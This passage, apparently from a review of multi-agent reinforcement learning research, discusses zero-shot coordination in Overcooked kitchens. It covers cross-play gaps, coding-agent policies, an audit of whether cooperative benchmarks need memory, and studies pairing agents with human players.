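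The Test-Time Protocol Formation layouts have no button, so the cooks have to use some kind of signal, and the game shows them whether each delivery was right. Suppose the informed cook uses a different signal for each of the two recipes and never switches them. If the other cook misreads the first signal, it loses 20 points once and can then read both signals correctly for the rest of the episode. This requires a policy that changes its behaviour in response to what happens during play. A policy that always reads a signal the same way will fail with about half of all strangers.

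In the Demo Cook layouts, the cooks share a pot but have no button and get no feedback. When the informed cook adds the first ingredient, the other cook can see what they are making and fetch more of that ingredient.

### Other-play and fictitious co-play

Gessler and colleagues tried two methods designed for unfamiliar partners. The first, other-play, comes from Hu and colleagues, who explain it with a variation on their lever game. Nine of the ten levers still give 1 point if both players choose the same one, but the tenth gives 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, and strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. Other-play chooses the 0.9 lever because it is the only one a stranger can single out.

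Other-play finds such choices by changing the labels during training. The designer first lists the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling it that leave the rules and payoffs the same. In every episode, each agent then sees the game under its own randomly chosen relabelling φ. Agent 1 therefore learns to maximise

E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

where J is the expected return and φ(π₂) is its partner's policy with the labels changed. In the cat-dog game, "cat" and "dog" would be swapped for the partner half the time. Using the light would then average 0 and removing the wall would earn 5, so the agents would learn to remove the wall.

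In OvercookedV2, the relabelling swaps the two ingredients. This discourages codes such as "an item on the left counter means onions", but "I put down the ingredient I want" still works after a swap, and so does "I put down the one I don't want". Two runs of other-play could learn opposite rules, which may be one reason the method didn't close the gap.

The second method, fictitious co-play, comes from *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), which used a kitchen with tomato soup. The method trains one agent with a population of partners. Gessler and colleagues trained eight self-play agents and saved each at three points in its training, so that the population included beginners as well as experts. They froze all 24 copies and trained a new agent to play well with any of them.

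The table gives each method's self-play score, followed by its cross-play score. A negative score means the cooks lost more points than they earned, mostly by delivering the wrong dish.

| Layout | Self-play PPO | More starting states | Other-play | Fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
| Grounded, ring | 164 / −12 | 165 / −16 | 121 / −9 | 86 / 6 |
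| Test-time, simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 |
| Test-time, wide | 194 / −30 | 137 / −12 | 175 / −11 | 95 / 23 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 195 / 40 | 192 / 60 | 162 / 62 | 45 / 13 |

Extra starting states no longer solve the problem. They helped most in the simple Demo Cook layout, where the cooks can see the recipe from the pot and don't need a code. In the four layouts where the cooks must exchange information some other way, cross-play scores stayed below zero.

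Other-play did better than ordinary self-play in cross-play on every layout, but the improvement was often small, and its scores were still close to zero on the four layouts that required a signal. Fictitious co-play had the best cross-play scores on those four, though they were low too, and it did worst on Demo Cook. Its self-play scores were also poor, perhaps partly because the agent never trained with a copy of itself. Gessler and colleagues note that a population larger than eight might have helped.

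### Language models in the same position

Language models have an advantage over agents that learn from scratch because they can read the rules and reason about what a stranger would do. Hayler and colleagues tested whether the models use this advantage in nine simple games, each designed around one difficulty in coordination. They told the models that their partners would be built independently. Some models chose each move themselves. Others wrote a program for both players in one attempt, and the researchers then paired one player's half with the other player's half from a different program.

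The models did badly, even though several noticed the safe option in the cat-dog game. In one episode, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, reasoned that any code would be arbitrary but still turned on the light to mean "cat". GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that the natural reading was "dog". The programs often relied on alphabetical order but didn't agree on what the order was. Some wrongly put "on" before "off" and so matched "cat" with "on". Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1 and so matched "cat" with "off".

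As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time. When Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was an identical copy of itself, it removed the wall about 5% of the time and otherwise always turned the light on, whichever animal it saw. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe strategy in the original game.

A short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions and role divisions led the models to remove the wall consistently. But in games where players have to establish a convention as they play, the instruction made the models keep choosing the safe option instead.

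### Programs written by coding agents

In November 2026, some of the same researchers revised this picture in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi et al., 2026), which used newer models and let them test and improve their programs. Each coding agent, a language model connected to tools for writing and running code, received the rules of an OvercookedV2 layout and a simulator that it could run but whose source code it couldn't read. It had two hours to write a policy for each cook, without internet access or any programs from other runs. The finished policy was an ordinary program that didn't call the language model during play.

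Each model wrote six sets of policies per layout, with a differently worded prompt each time. Chirra and colleagues then paired policies from different runs and ran 1,024 games per pairing. The table compares the policies' cross-play scores with the best score from any earlier learning method. The earlier methods include the four above and two more, MEP and GAMMA, that train against a population of partners. MEP has the highest earlier score on the grounded ring, and GAMMA has the highest on the simple test-time layout.

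| Layout | Best earlier method | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, simple | 46 | 129 | 130 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded, ring | 83 | 133 | 130 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-time, simple | 7 | 155 | 168 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-time, wide | 23 | 202 | 120 | 177 | 218 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 112 | 174 | 197 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 62 | 162 | 193 | 211 | 203 |

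All four models beat every earlier method on all six layouts. On the wide test-time layout, Claude Fable 5.1's policies scored 218 with unfamiliar partners. PPO agents trained in self-play scored −30 with unfamiliar partners and 194 with their own. Some gaps between self-play and cross-play scores remain. On the same layout, Claude Opus 5 scored 209 in self-play and 120 in cross-play.

In the simple grounded layout, one GPT-6 Astra policy presses the button when the pot is ready for a new batch, or when the cook starts adding the wrong ingredient. It also estimates how fast its partner works, to avoid incurring the button's penalty too early.

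In the simple test-time layout, another GPT-6 Astra policy records which ingredient the cook adds after each signal and reuses the signals that led to the right dish. If the cook does nothing, the policy tries a different signal. If the signal changes after cooking has begun, the matching cook policy treats the change as a correction and can set the unwanted dish aside instead of serving it. Unlike a fixed code, these policies let each side adapt to the other.

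The coding agents had no partners from other runs, but they could write their own. According to a log from one of its runs, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote partners that interpreted signals differently and found that some couldn't understand its own signals. It then added a rule to switch to another signal if the pot stayed empty or the wrong ingredient went in. "Self-play only" describes the feedback from the official tests, which paired each policy with itself, but the stronger models also used their time to prepare for unfamiliar partners.

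### Better models or more testing?

Chirra and colleagues also had three of the models write a program in one attempt, as Hayler's team had done. GPT-6 Astra's programs already beat the best earlier method on all six layouts, with cross-play scores between 119 and 186. GPT-5.6 Sol gained much more from testing and revising. Its score rose from 101 to 202 on the wide test-time layout and from 69 to 155 on the simple one.

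Across three models and ten environments, including two card games, revised programs did better than single attempts in 25 of 30 comparisons. But on the wide test-time layout, GPT-6 Astra scored 185 in a single attempt and 177 after revising.

Weaker models did much worse, especially where the cooks had to agree on signals during play. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 8 and 4 on the two test-time layouts, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 57 and 73. But newer models don't always coordinate better when they have to choose moves on the spot. Hayler and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall in the cat-dog game far less often than GPT-5.2.

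The wording of the goal also affected the results. Chirra and colleagues told the coding agents that independently written partners would join them, and warned them against private conventions. When the researchers asked only for the highest self-play score, the stronger models achieved higher self-play scores and a larger gap, so they were better at inventing private conventions as well as at avoiding them.

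### Had the models seen the answers?

Gessler's paper was public before these models came out, so they might have learned about the layouts in training. Chirra and colleagues asked four models to name the six layouts, describe their difficulties and draw their floor plans.

| Model | Layouts named, out of 6 | Overall knowledge score, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0.21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 0.10 |
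| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | 0.71 |

No model drew a layout exactly. GPT-6 Astra's answers showed the least knowledge of the benchmark, but it beat Claude Fable 5.1 in cross-play on three of the six layouts and lost on the other three, so knowledge of the benchmark gave no clear advantage. This check is limited because a model may have learned an idea without being able to name its source, and because the Opus model that answered these questions is newer than the one in the main comparison.

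New layouts are a stronger test because nobody could have published solutions to them. Chirra and colleagues designed two, Block Grid and Pipeline Cook, that combine several difficulties.

| Player | Block Grid: self-play / cross-play | Pipeline Cook: self-play / cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 90 / 31 | 80 / 36 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 51 / 45 | 64 / 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67 / 69 | 77 / 73 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74 / 66 | 81 / 77 |
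| Claude Fable 5.1 | 76 / 64 | 80 / 75 |

The coding agents again had small gaps and the best cross-play scores. Their lead was smaller than on most of the original layouts, and PPO had the highest self-play score on Block Grid. Memorised solutions can't explain these results, but general knowledge of Overcooked and how people coordinate probably helped.

### How fair the comparison is

Chirra and colleagues copied most of the earlier methods' scores from Gessler's paper, which used ten training runs per method and 500 games per pairing. The comparison is therefore between six runs and ten, with different amounts of testing, but this hardly matters for gaps as wide as the one between 218 and −30.

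The difference in what the two kinds of agent know matters more. A coding agent reads the rules and draws on what its model learned from human writing, whereas a PPO agent starts with random behaviour and learns only from rewards. The result shows that current language models can solve these layouts, but it does not show that writing programs is a better way to learn from the same information.

Shared knowledge may also make it easier for the agents to work together. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may use and interpret signals in similar ways. Policies by different models worked well together, and pairs from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 generally did best. But a partner without that shared background, such as a PPO agent with its own habits, could be harder to work with. Chirra and colleagues also didn't test the kitchen policies with people,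 and they warn against treating the results as evidence of safe or effective real-world coordination with humans.

The advantage doesn't extend to every cooperative game. In two-player Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, the best learning method scored 24.4 out of 25 in cross-play, while the best coding agents scored about 19.5 when they had to work out their own conventions. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write a program that tracks what a long series of hints implies, but that a recurrent network can learn to do this over billions of training steps.

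## An audit of 37 scenarios: do cooperative benchmarks need memory and coordination?

OvercookedV2 hides the recipe from one cook so that the pair has to share information. But hiding information from agents doesn't guarantee that they need it. In the corridor, the mover whose goal was always on the left did just as well without seeing it. Several groups have now checked how many well-known benchmarks have the same flaw.

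### When a memorised list of moves is enough

If a world always starts in the same state and nothing in it happens at random, a team can get the best possible return even if every agent ignores its observations. Each agent can follow a fixed list of the moves it made in one run of the best joint policy, because the same moves always give the same result. If the policy itself makes random choices, the list can come from the best of many runs, which scores at least as well as their average.

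Researchers call this an open-loop policy. It depends only on the time step and on which agent is acting, while a closed-loop policy also uses observations. In a world like this, hiding any amount of the board doesn't change the best possible score. A list works only if every partner sticks to its own, so it is the most rigid kind of convention. For example, a cook who runs one step late may block a partner who isn't looking.

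### The StarCraft benchmark and SMACv2

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), which is not a gridworld, was for years perhaps the most popular test of cooperative learning. Each agent commands one unit in a battle against the game's built-in opponent and sees only what is within that unit's range. Each of the 14 maps always starts with the same units in the same places.

In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2023) trained agents that received only the time step and their own identity. They used MAPPO and QMIX, another method that lets a team share information during training. On some maps, these MAPPO teams won as often as MAPPO teams that could observe the battle. On others they won less often but still did well. At least one of the two methods learned a good open-loop policy on all but four maps.

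Ellis and colleagues also tried to predict QMIX's estimate of the team's future reward from the time step alone, and the error was 5 to 10% for most of an episode. This is weaker evidence, because the value of a position can be predictable even when the best move is not. In the corridor, a mover that receives the bit can expect 0.729 at the start wherever the goal is, but it needs the bit to know which way to go.

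SMACv2 picks each team's units and starting positions at random and gives units their real sight and attack ranges. On all 15 of its maps, the agents that saw only the current timestep failed to learn a good policy.

Randomness forces agents to look, but not necessarily to share what they see. Ellis and colleagues define partial observability as meaningful when one agent observes something that matters to another agent's choices and that the other agent neither knows nor can infer. The corridor meets this definition only if the goal's side varies and the mover can't see the goal from where it starts. Ordinary SMAC rarely meets it, because units can see further than they can shoot and so can simply attack any enemy in view.

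They therefore added a harder variant in which only the first unit to spot an enemy is sure to keep seeing it. Each teammate gets one random draw, and if it loses, that enemy stays invisible to it for the rest of the battle. Teams of six came close to solving some of the maps when every teammate won the draw, but struggled to reach even modest win rates when every teammate lost. Giving teammates a 50% chance of winning the draw was hardly better than giving them no chance.

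### Memory-improvability

Tao and colleagues have a simple test for single-agent worlds. A world is memory-improvable if agents with more information about its state score higher than agents with less, with other factors roughly equal. They take the gap between the two scores as the part that a good memory could recover. Their Battleship comparison is an example, and they found such gaps in several grid tasks:

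- **T-Maze.** The agent learns in the first cell whether to turn up or down at the far end of a hallway. The right turn earns 4 and the wrong one loses 0.1. Without memory the agent has to guess, for an average of 1.95 before discounting, while one remembered bit earns the full 4.
- **RockSample.** A rover on an 11×11 or 15×15 board has to collect good rocks and avoid bad ones. Its sensor is always right about a rock in its own cell but only 75% reliable at the greatest distance. The better-informed agent sees a list of its latest reading for every rock.
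- **Mazes built in NAVIX.** The agent sees only the 3×2 cells in front of it, and the start and goal positions are random. Tao and colleagues kept two of these mazes and dropped a third, where the goal was so hard to find that none of their learning methods could cope.

Over 30 seeds, three methods with memory beat the memoryless agents on every task in the suite, but did worse than the better-informed agents.

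Tao and colleagues also found that recurrent networks can help for reasons unrelated to remembering. In RockSample, the agent given the full list of readings learned better with a recurrent network, even though the list held everything it needed to remember. With some simulated robots, recurrent agents that saw only part of the state beat reactive agents that saw all of it. A high score from a recurrent policy therefore does not prove that a task needs memory.

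Teams add a further difficulty because an agent may lack information it has never observed. For example, a cook may never have seen the recipe, so memory can't supply it.

### What the audit measured

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, audited 37 scenarios from popular benchmarks for cooperative agents. They trained reactive and recurrent teams with both IPPO and MAPPO, using 10 random seeds for each. They skipped MAPPO in the original Overcooked because every cook already sees the whole kitchen, so MAPPO's shared evaluator would have no extra information.

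Their first measure is the memory gap, the difference in return between recurrent and reactive teams:

J(recurrent) − J(reactive)

They pair the runs by seed and use a statistical test to check that the typical difference is above zero.

The other measures use conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), which is how much learning X reduces uncertainty about Y when Z is already known. Tessera and colleagues divide each measure by the uncertainty about the action given Z, so the results run from 0 to 1. Below, *h* is an agent's history before the current step, *o* is its current observation and *a* is its action, with subscripts for agents *i* and *j*.

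**History–action relevance** is the amount that an agent's history reveals about its action beyond what its current observation reveals:

I(hᵢ; aᵢ | oᵢ)

For an agent that solves T-Maze, this is 1 at the end of the hallway, because the view there is the same whichever way the agent should turn, and it must use the clue it remembers to choose.

**Private information flow** is the amount that one agent's history and observation reveal about a teammate's action, beyond what the teammate itself knows:

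I(hᵢ, oᵢ; aⱼ | hⱼ, oⱼ)

**Same-step coupling** is the amount that two agents' simultaneous actions reveal about each other, given what both currently see:

I(aᵢ; aⱼ | oᵢ, oⱼ)

It would be high for two cooks who always go to opposite sides of the kitchen, even though they can't tell from their current views which side to take.

**Directed influence** is the amount that one agent's past reveals about a teammate's next action, given the teammate's own past, averaged over the T steps of an episode:

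(1/T) Σₜ I(hᵢ; aⱼ | hⱼ)

This formula leaves out the teammate's current observation, so it can capture one agent's effect on what the other sees. For example, if one cook puts an onion on a counter and the other picks it up, the first cook's past helps predict the second cook's move.

### The shuffled baseline and its limits

Estimates of mutual information from limited data tend to be above zero even when two variables are unrelated. Tessera and colleagues therefore shuffle the order of each agent's actions within every episode, which breaks any link between the actions and what came before, and recompute the measures. They count a property as present only if the real value exceeds the average shuffled one. They also take the highest value across agents and training methods, so a property counts as absent only if no agent showed it under any method. A finding of absence is therefore fairly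 strong evidence, while a finding of presence is fairly weak because it can rest on one agent trained with one method.

The baseline doesn't capture another error. A reactive policy can't use its history, so its true history–action relevance is zero. But in Cramped Room, the estimate was 0.16 for reactive cooks and 0.08 for recurrent ones. It was also higher for reactive cooks in three of the other four original kitchens. This is probably because the estimator compares similar observations instead of identical ones, so the history helps identify which one the agent actually had. The baseline doesn't include this effect because shuffling also breaks the link between an action and the current observation.

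In every scenario, the true value of private information flow is zero for any team whose members act separately. Each agent chooses its action from its own history and observation, with some randomness of its own, so once the history and observation are held fixed, nothing a teammate knows can help predict the action. A positive estimate means that the estimator hasn't held the history and observation fixed precisely enough. Directed influence can be above zero because it doesn't hold the current observation fixed.

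None of this affects the memory gap, which is calculated from scores. Tessera and colleagues require both a significant gap and a history–action relevance above the baseline to conclude that memory helped. All 37 scenarios met the second condition, so the verdicts depend only on whether the gap was significant.

### What the audit found

The table gives the number of scenarios in each suite that met each criterion.

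| Suite | What it is | Scenarios | Memory raised the score | Private information flow | Same-step coupling | Directed influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | particles moving in open space | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | StarCraft-style battles in JAX | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, random maps | the same, in the style of SMACv2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax | robots whose parts are separate agents | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
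| Hanabi | card game | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked | gridworld | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| OvercookedV2 | gridworld | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

Memory helped in 16 of the 37 scenarios, none of them gridworlds. The only gridworlds in the audit are the two kitchen suites, so it provides no evidence about predator-prey, traffic junction or foraging.

The result for the original Overcooked is unsurprising, because both cooks see the whole kitchen. Same-step coupling appeared in all five layouts, but it was only 0.01 or 0.02 on a scale that goes up to 1.

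One of five Overcooked layouts (20%) met the criterion for private information flow, compared with nine of 11 (82%) in OvercookedV2. Tessera and colleagues take this as confirmation that the measure works, since the new version was meant to hide information from teammates. The rise may well reflect the change in design, but the true value should be zero in both versions, so the measure can't be used to tell how much information passes between the cooks. Five of the 11 layouts are the original kitchens, rerun in the new version, so at least three of the nine that met the criterion must be kitchens that Carroll's team had designed with nothing hidden.

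Memory helped on all 12 battle maps, including the nine based on original SMAC maps. This seems to conflict with Ellis and colleagues' finding that agents could win many SMAC battles without observing them. Some of the gain may come from counting steps rather than inferring hidden information. An agent that plays back a list of moves has to know which step it is on. A recurrent policy can count steps, but a reactive one needs to see a clock or work out the time from its view. SMAX is also a rewrite of SMAC, so its battles may unfold differently.

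The three MPE tasks show how the information available to agents changes what they learn. In one, each of two agents sees the other's goal and can send the other agent a message of ten numbers at every step. Recurrent teams had the lowest history–action relevance in this task, about 0.06, probably because an agent could read its goal from the latest message. In another, a speaker that can't move guides a listener through a channel of only three numbers, and directed influence was highest, at over 0.15. In the third, agents have no channel and must each cover a different landmark, and history–action relevance was highest.

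### Teams that succeed without looking

A year before the audit, *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2025) showed how a team can score well while ignoring almost everything around it. In its Prediction Game, four agents each choose an action and guess what the other three will choose. The team earns reward for correct guesses, and each agent sees only what its two neighbours did on the previous step.

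The agents themselves choose the actions they have to predict, so they can make the game easy by settling into fixed habits. Tessera and colleagues also trained blind teams, which received no observations, not even the time step. They then replaced two members of each team with programs that cycle through the actions in a fixed order, starting at a random point.

| Team | Score with its own partners | Score with two partners replaced |
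|---|---|---|
| recurrent | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| reactive | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| recurrent, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| reactive, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind teams did nearly as well as the teams that could see when playing with their own partners, and about equally well after the replacement. The agents that could see had evidently learned to make little use of what they saw.

Tessera and colleagues trained new agents from scratch alongside two of the cycling programs, whose behavior the agents couldn't change. This time the recurrent agents learned to identify the cycles and predict the next action, so the networks were capable of more than the earlier agents had learned. The reactive agents did worse, and the blind ones failed to predict the programs' actions.

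The Prediction Game is an extreme case because nothing hidden in it matters until an outsider joins, but some standard benchmarks are nearly as extreme. In the same study, blind agents achieved reasonable returns on several MaBrax robots, even without access to a clock.

### Why a hidden recipe did not reward memory

OvercookedV2 doesn't allow this kind of shortcut, because its random recipes stop the cooks from agreeing in advance on what to make. PPO teams score well with their own partners on the layouts built around a hidden recipe, so the cooks must be communicating information about the recipe. The question is why the cook who receives it doesn't need to remember it.

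One likely reason is that the signal stays in view. If the informed cook leaves an onion on a particular counter, the other cook can see it whenever it looks there. In the Demo Cook layouts, the shared pot serves as the same kind of signal. A good convention may turn a memory problem into one that a reactive policy can solve.

Self-play also removes the main use of memory in the test-time layouts, which is learning a stranger's code. The audit paired agents only with their training partners, so it could not show whether memory helps with strangers.

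Training problems could also hide a benefit of memory. A recurrent policy can always match a reactive one by ignoring its memory, so if it scores lower, training has failed to find a policy that does at least as well. This happened often in the kitchens. The median gap was −220 points, or 11 soups, in the original Asymmetric Advantages and −61 in the simple Demo Cook layout. Among the six new OvercookedV2 layouts, only the wide test-time one had a positive gap, of just 0.9 points. Tessera and colleagues tuned only the learning rate for OvercookedV2 and trained for 30 million steps on the new layouts and 10 million on the old ones. More tuning or longer training might have changed some of these results.

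The policies that Chirra and colleagues obtained from coding agents show that teams can score higher than the trained PPO teams did on the test-time layouts. Each of these programs has a private memory, and the agent that wrote it decided what to store there. When paired with their own partners, programs by the four main models beat the PPO teams on both test-time layouts, by 15 to 37 points on the wide one and 16 to 35 on the simple one, but did no better than PPO on the two grounded layouts. The programs differ from PPO policies in much more than memory, so the comparison doesn't show that memory produced the gains.

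Tessera and colleagues likewise note that all their measures describe the policies that IPPO and MAPPO learned, so a stronger or weaker algorithm could give a different picture of the same scenario. In Hanabi, for example, recurrent teams had no significant advantage in the audit, but Tessera and colleagues attribute this to IPPO and MAPPO failing to make good use of memory in a game that depends on interpreting hints. In the 2025 study, the agents could also see every discarded card, so they had less to remember.

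The most useful next experiment for OvercookedV2 would be to repeat the memory comparison in cross-play, where agents are paired with unfamiliar partners. If recurrent agents still did no better than reactive ones, even when trained with methods designed for such partners, that would be much stronger evidence that the layouts don't test memory.

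## CoGrid and human players in the Overcooked kitchen

An agent that does well in cross-play, which tests it with other programs, may still cook badly with a person. To test this, researchers need a kitchen that runs fast enough for training and that people can play online. Chase McDonald and Cleotilde Gonzalez of Carnegie Mellon University built one and describe it in an April 2026 paper, *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*. CoGrid is a library of multi-agent gridworlds in MiniGrid's style, and the Multi-User Gymnasium (MUG) puts such worlds on the web for people to play.

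### How CoGrid adds agents to MiniGrid

Unlike MiniGrid, CoGrid treats an agent as a grid object, like a door or a key, so a world can hold any number of agents. Designers choose what each agent observes from a list of named features, such as its distance to the nearest plate or to the other cook, and each agent can receive its own reward.

CoGrid also has an action for doing nothing, which a cook may need when letting a partner past. A MiniGrid agent works alone and seldom has a reason to wait. Picking up and dropping share one action. Designers can also replace turning and stepping forward with direct moves in four directions, which are easier for a person at a keyboard.

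The same CoGrid code runs on NumPy, the usual Python library for arrays of numbers, or on JAX, depending on one setting. With 1,024 kitchens running at once on a single graphics card, the JAX version of Overcooked reached 5.6 million steps a second, about twice the speed of JaxMARL. The NumPy version runs at only about 450 steps a second, compared with 3,400 for the original Overcooked program. But a game for people needs only a few steps a second, and the NumPy version can run in a web browser. Researchers can therefore train an agent on JAX and then let people play with it in the same world.

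### Hiding network delay

A researcher builds a MUG experiment as a series of pages, such as instructions, a waiting room, the game and a survey. MUG pairs people with each other or with trained agents. The simplest way to run the game is on a server, but then the player sees the result of each key press only after a round trip to the server, which makes a fast game unplayable on a slow connection.

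MUG can instead run the game in the player's own browser. That removes the delay for a person playing with an AI. Two people are harder to connect because each browser runs its own copy of the world and needs both players' actions to advance it. MUG solves this with rollback, a technique from online fighting games:

1. Both browsers start from the same state with the same random seed.
2. When player A presses a key, A's browser applies the action at once. It doesn't yet know what B did, so it assumes that B repeated the previous action.
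3. B's real action arrives a moment later. If the guess was right, nothing changes.
4. If the guess was wrong, A's browser returns to the last state for which it had both actions, replays the steps since then correctly, and shows only the result.

Rollback only works if the same seed and actions always give the same result. Otherwise, the two copies of the world would drift apart. The developers ran all their own studies on a server, so those studies don't show how well rollback works with real players. MUG also has no text chat, so players can signal only through their actions.

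### The study in Cramped Room

To demonstrate the tools, the developers rebuilt Cramped Room, the simplest of the five original layouts, and trained a PPO agent in self-play. They recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person played 20 episodes with the same partner, which was either the agent or another person. The developers excluded people who did nothing on at least 97.5% of steps or who left the web page for 90% of an episode. After these exclusions, 23 of the 29 people who played with the agent and 18 of the 20 human pairs remained.

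Two copies of the agent delivered about 7.5 dishes per episode. People paired with the agent delivered far fewer, and their scores didn't change significantly over the 20 episodes, while human pairs improved steadily. The developers suggest that the agent could do most of the work alone, so a person's learning had little effect on the score. People did deliver a growing share of the dishes themselves.

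The developers call these studies "proof-of-concept demonstrations", and the design doesn't support stronger claims. They tested one agent in one kitchen and recruited the two groups separately instead of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed from the start.

### Training with a model of human play

In a 2019 study, Carroll and colleagues tested whether agents cook better with people if they train with an imitation of a person. They recorded about 16 games between people on each layout, then used behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to predict the action a person took in each situation. A model trained on half of the recordings served as the training partner for a PPO agent. A second model, trained on the other half, stood in for an unfamiliar person in tests.

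The cloned players sometimes got stuck, for example by walking into each other, so the team made them act at random after three steps in the same position. Agents that trained with a competent cloned player from the start often never learned to cook well, because the cloned player could earn the rewards alone. On four of the five layouts, the team therefore began with self-play and gradually switched to the cloned partner.

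In simulation, self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves, but they struggled to match even a simple imitation of human play when their partner was the human stand-in. Agents trained with the human model did much better.

The team then recruited 60 people, who each played all five layouts with one of three kinds of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored highest on three layouts and about the same as the best alternative on the other two. Overall, it did significantly better than agents trained by self-play or together in a small population.

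The advantage over self-play was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games, many because the person was getting in the agent's way instead of cooking, apparently to see what would make it fail. With uncooperative games included, the advantage just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

The self-play agents made obvious mistakes. In Asymmetric Advantages they used only the top pot, so if the person started filling the bottom one, the agent stood waiting for a delivery that never came. In Coordination Ring they would go only one way round and kept colliding with the person until the person gave way.

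It is less clear that the gain came from imitating people. A cloned player behaves more erratically than a trained agent, so its partner sees more of the kitchen's possible states, and that alone might help. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but Gessler and colleagues later found that much of the cross-play gap comes from unfamiliar states, which makes this explanation more plausible. The 2019 team also suggested a relevant experiment, training one agent on arbitrary layouts, which might force the agent to learn habits that people share, even through self-play.

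### Doing without human data

Recording people is slow and expensive. In 2021, *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* tested fictitious co-play, which trains agents without any recordings. In its study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute episodes with several kinds of agent. The fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more dishes than an agent trained with a model cloned from human play, which in turn outperformed a self-play agent.

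Agents that trained only with finished experts did much worse with people than agents whose training population also included beginners. One likely reason is that people spend most of an episode standing still, which an expert agent rarely does but a beginner may. Deliveries with a cloned human partner also rose with the size of the training population, from 9.1 with eight training partners to 10.6 with 32, and then levelled off.

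Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, ran an experiment much like the one the 2019 team had proposed. Their generator takes the walls of one of the five original layouts, places the pots, onions, plates and serving areas at random, and makes sure the cooks can still make soup. It can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens. The agent trained in self-play across these kitchens for three billion steps, without training on the original five.

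Eighty people then played with the agent and with rival agents in Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. The agent scored significantly higher with people than fictitious co-play agents did, even though those agents had trained in the same kitchens. It scored lower than E3T, which also trains in the test kitchen, with a partner that sometimes acts at random. On 100 newly generated layouts, E3T and fictitious co-play agents earned nothing with unfamiliar partners.

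Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent trained in a single kitchen learns a sequence of movements, such as going to the third cell from the left, whereas an agent trained in many kitchens has to learn what making soup involves. Extra training on one layout raised the agent's cross-play score there but lowered it on new layouts.

The team's first attempt to combine varied kitchens with varied partners failed. Adding E3T's erratic partner to the generated kitchens cut the cross-play score on the original layouts from about 131 to 28.

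Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) made the combination work in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They first trained a population of self-play agents across generated kitchens, then trained a new agent with copies of them saved early, midway and late in training. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the kitchen, which requires anticipating what the partner will do. When 73 people each played with six kinds of agent, this one scored highest in both Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring, without having trained on either. People also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others. E3T, the one method that had outscored training on varied kitchens alone, wasn't among the six, so the study doesn't show whether the new agent would beat it.

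The agent appears to adjust to its partner's skill. In one Coordination Ring situation, the upper pot needs one more onion and the nearer pot needs two. With a well-trained partner, the agent tends to use the nearer pot, since it can rely on the partner to add the last onion. With a beginner, it tends to fill the upper pot, so that at least one soup starts cooking. Zhang and colleagues could also read a rough estimate of the partner's skill from the agent's memory, and this estimate loosely matched how experienced the human players said they were.

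### What people do that test partners don't

Hu and colleagues introduced cross-play as a "cheap proxy" for coordination with people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers rarely check whether cross-play ranks agents in the same order as tests with people, and it plans a 100-person study of the question. The Overcooked results are mixed. In the 2021 study, fictitious co-play came first both with unfamiliar programs and with people. But in the study by Jha and colleagues, the agent trained in varied kitchens beat E3T in cross-play across the five original layouts and lost to E3T on the two layouts tested with people.

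One difference between human partners and agents is that people are slower. In the Cramped Room layout, Gessler and colleagues found almost no cross-play gap, yet the CoGrid agent delivered far fewer dishes with people than with its own copy. The two studies used different agents, but arbitrary conventions are unlikely to explain such a large drop in a layout where agents' conventions hardly clash. Some researchers now slow their agents down. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) limited its agents to the speed of an average player in a study with 119 participants.

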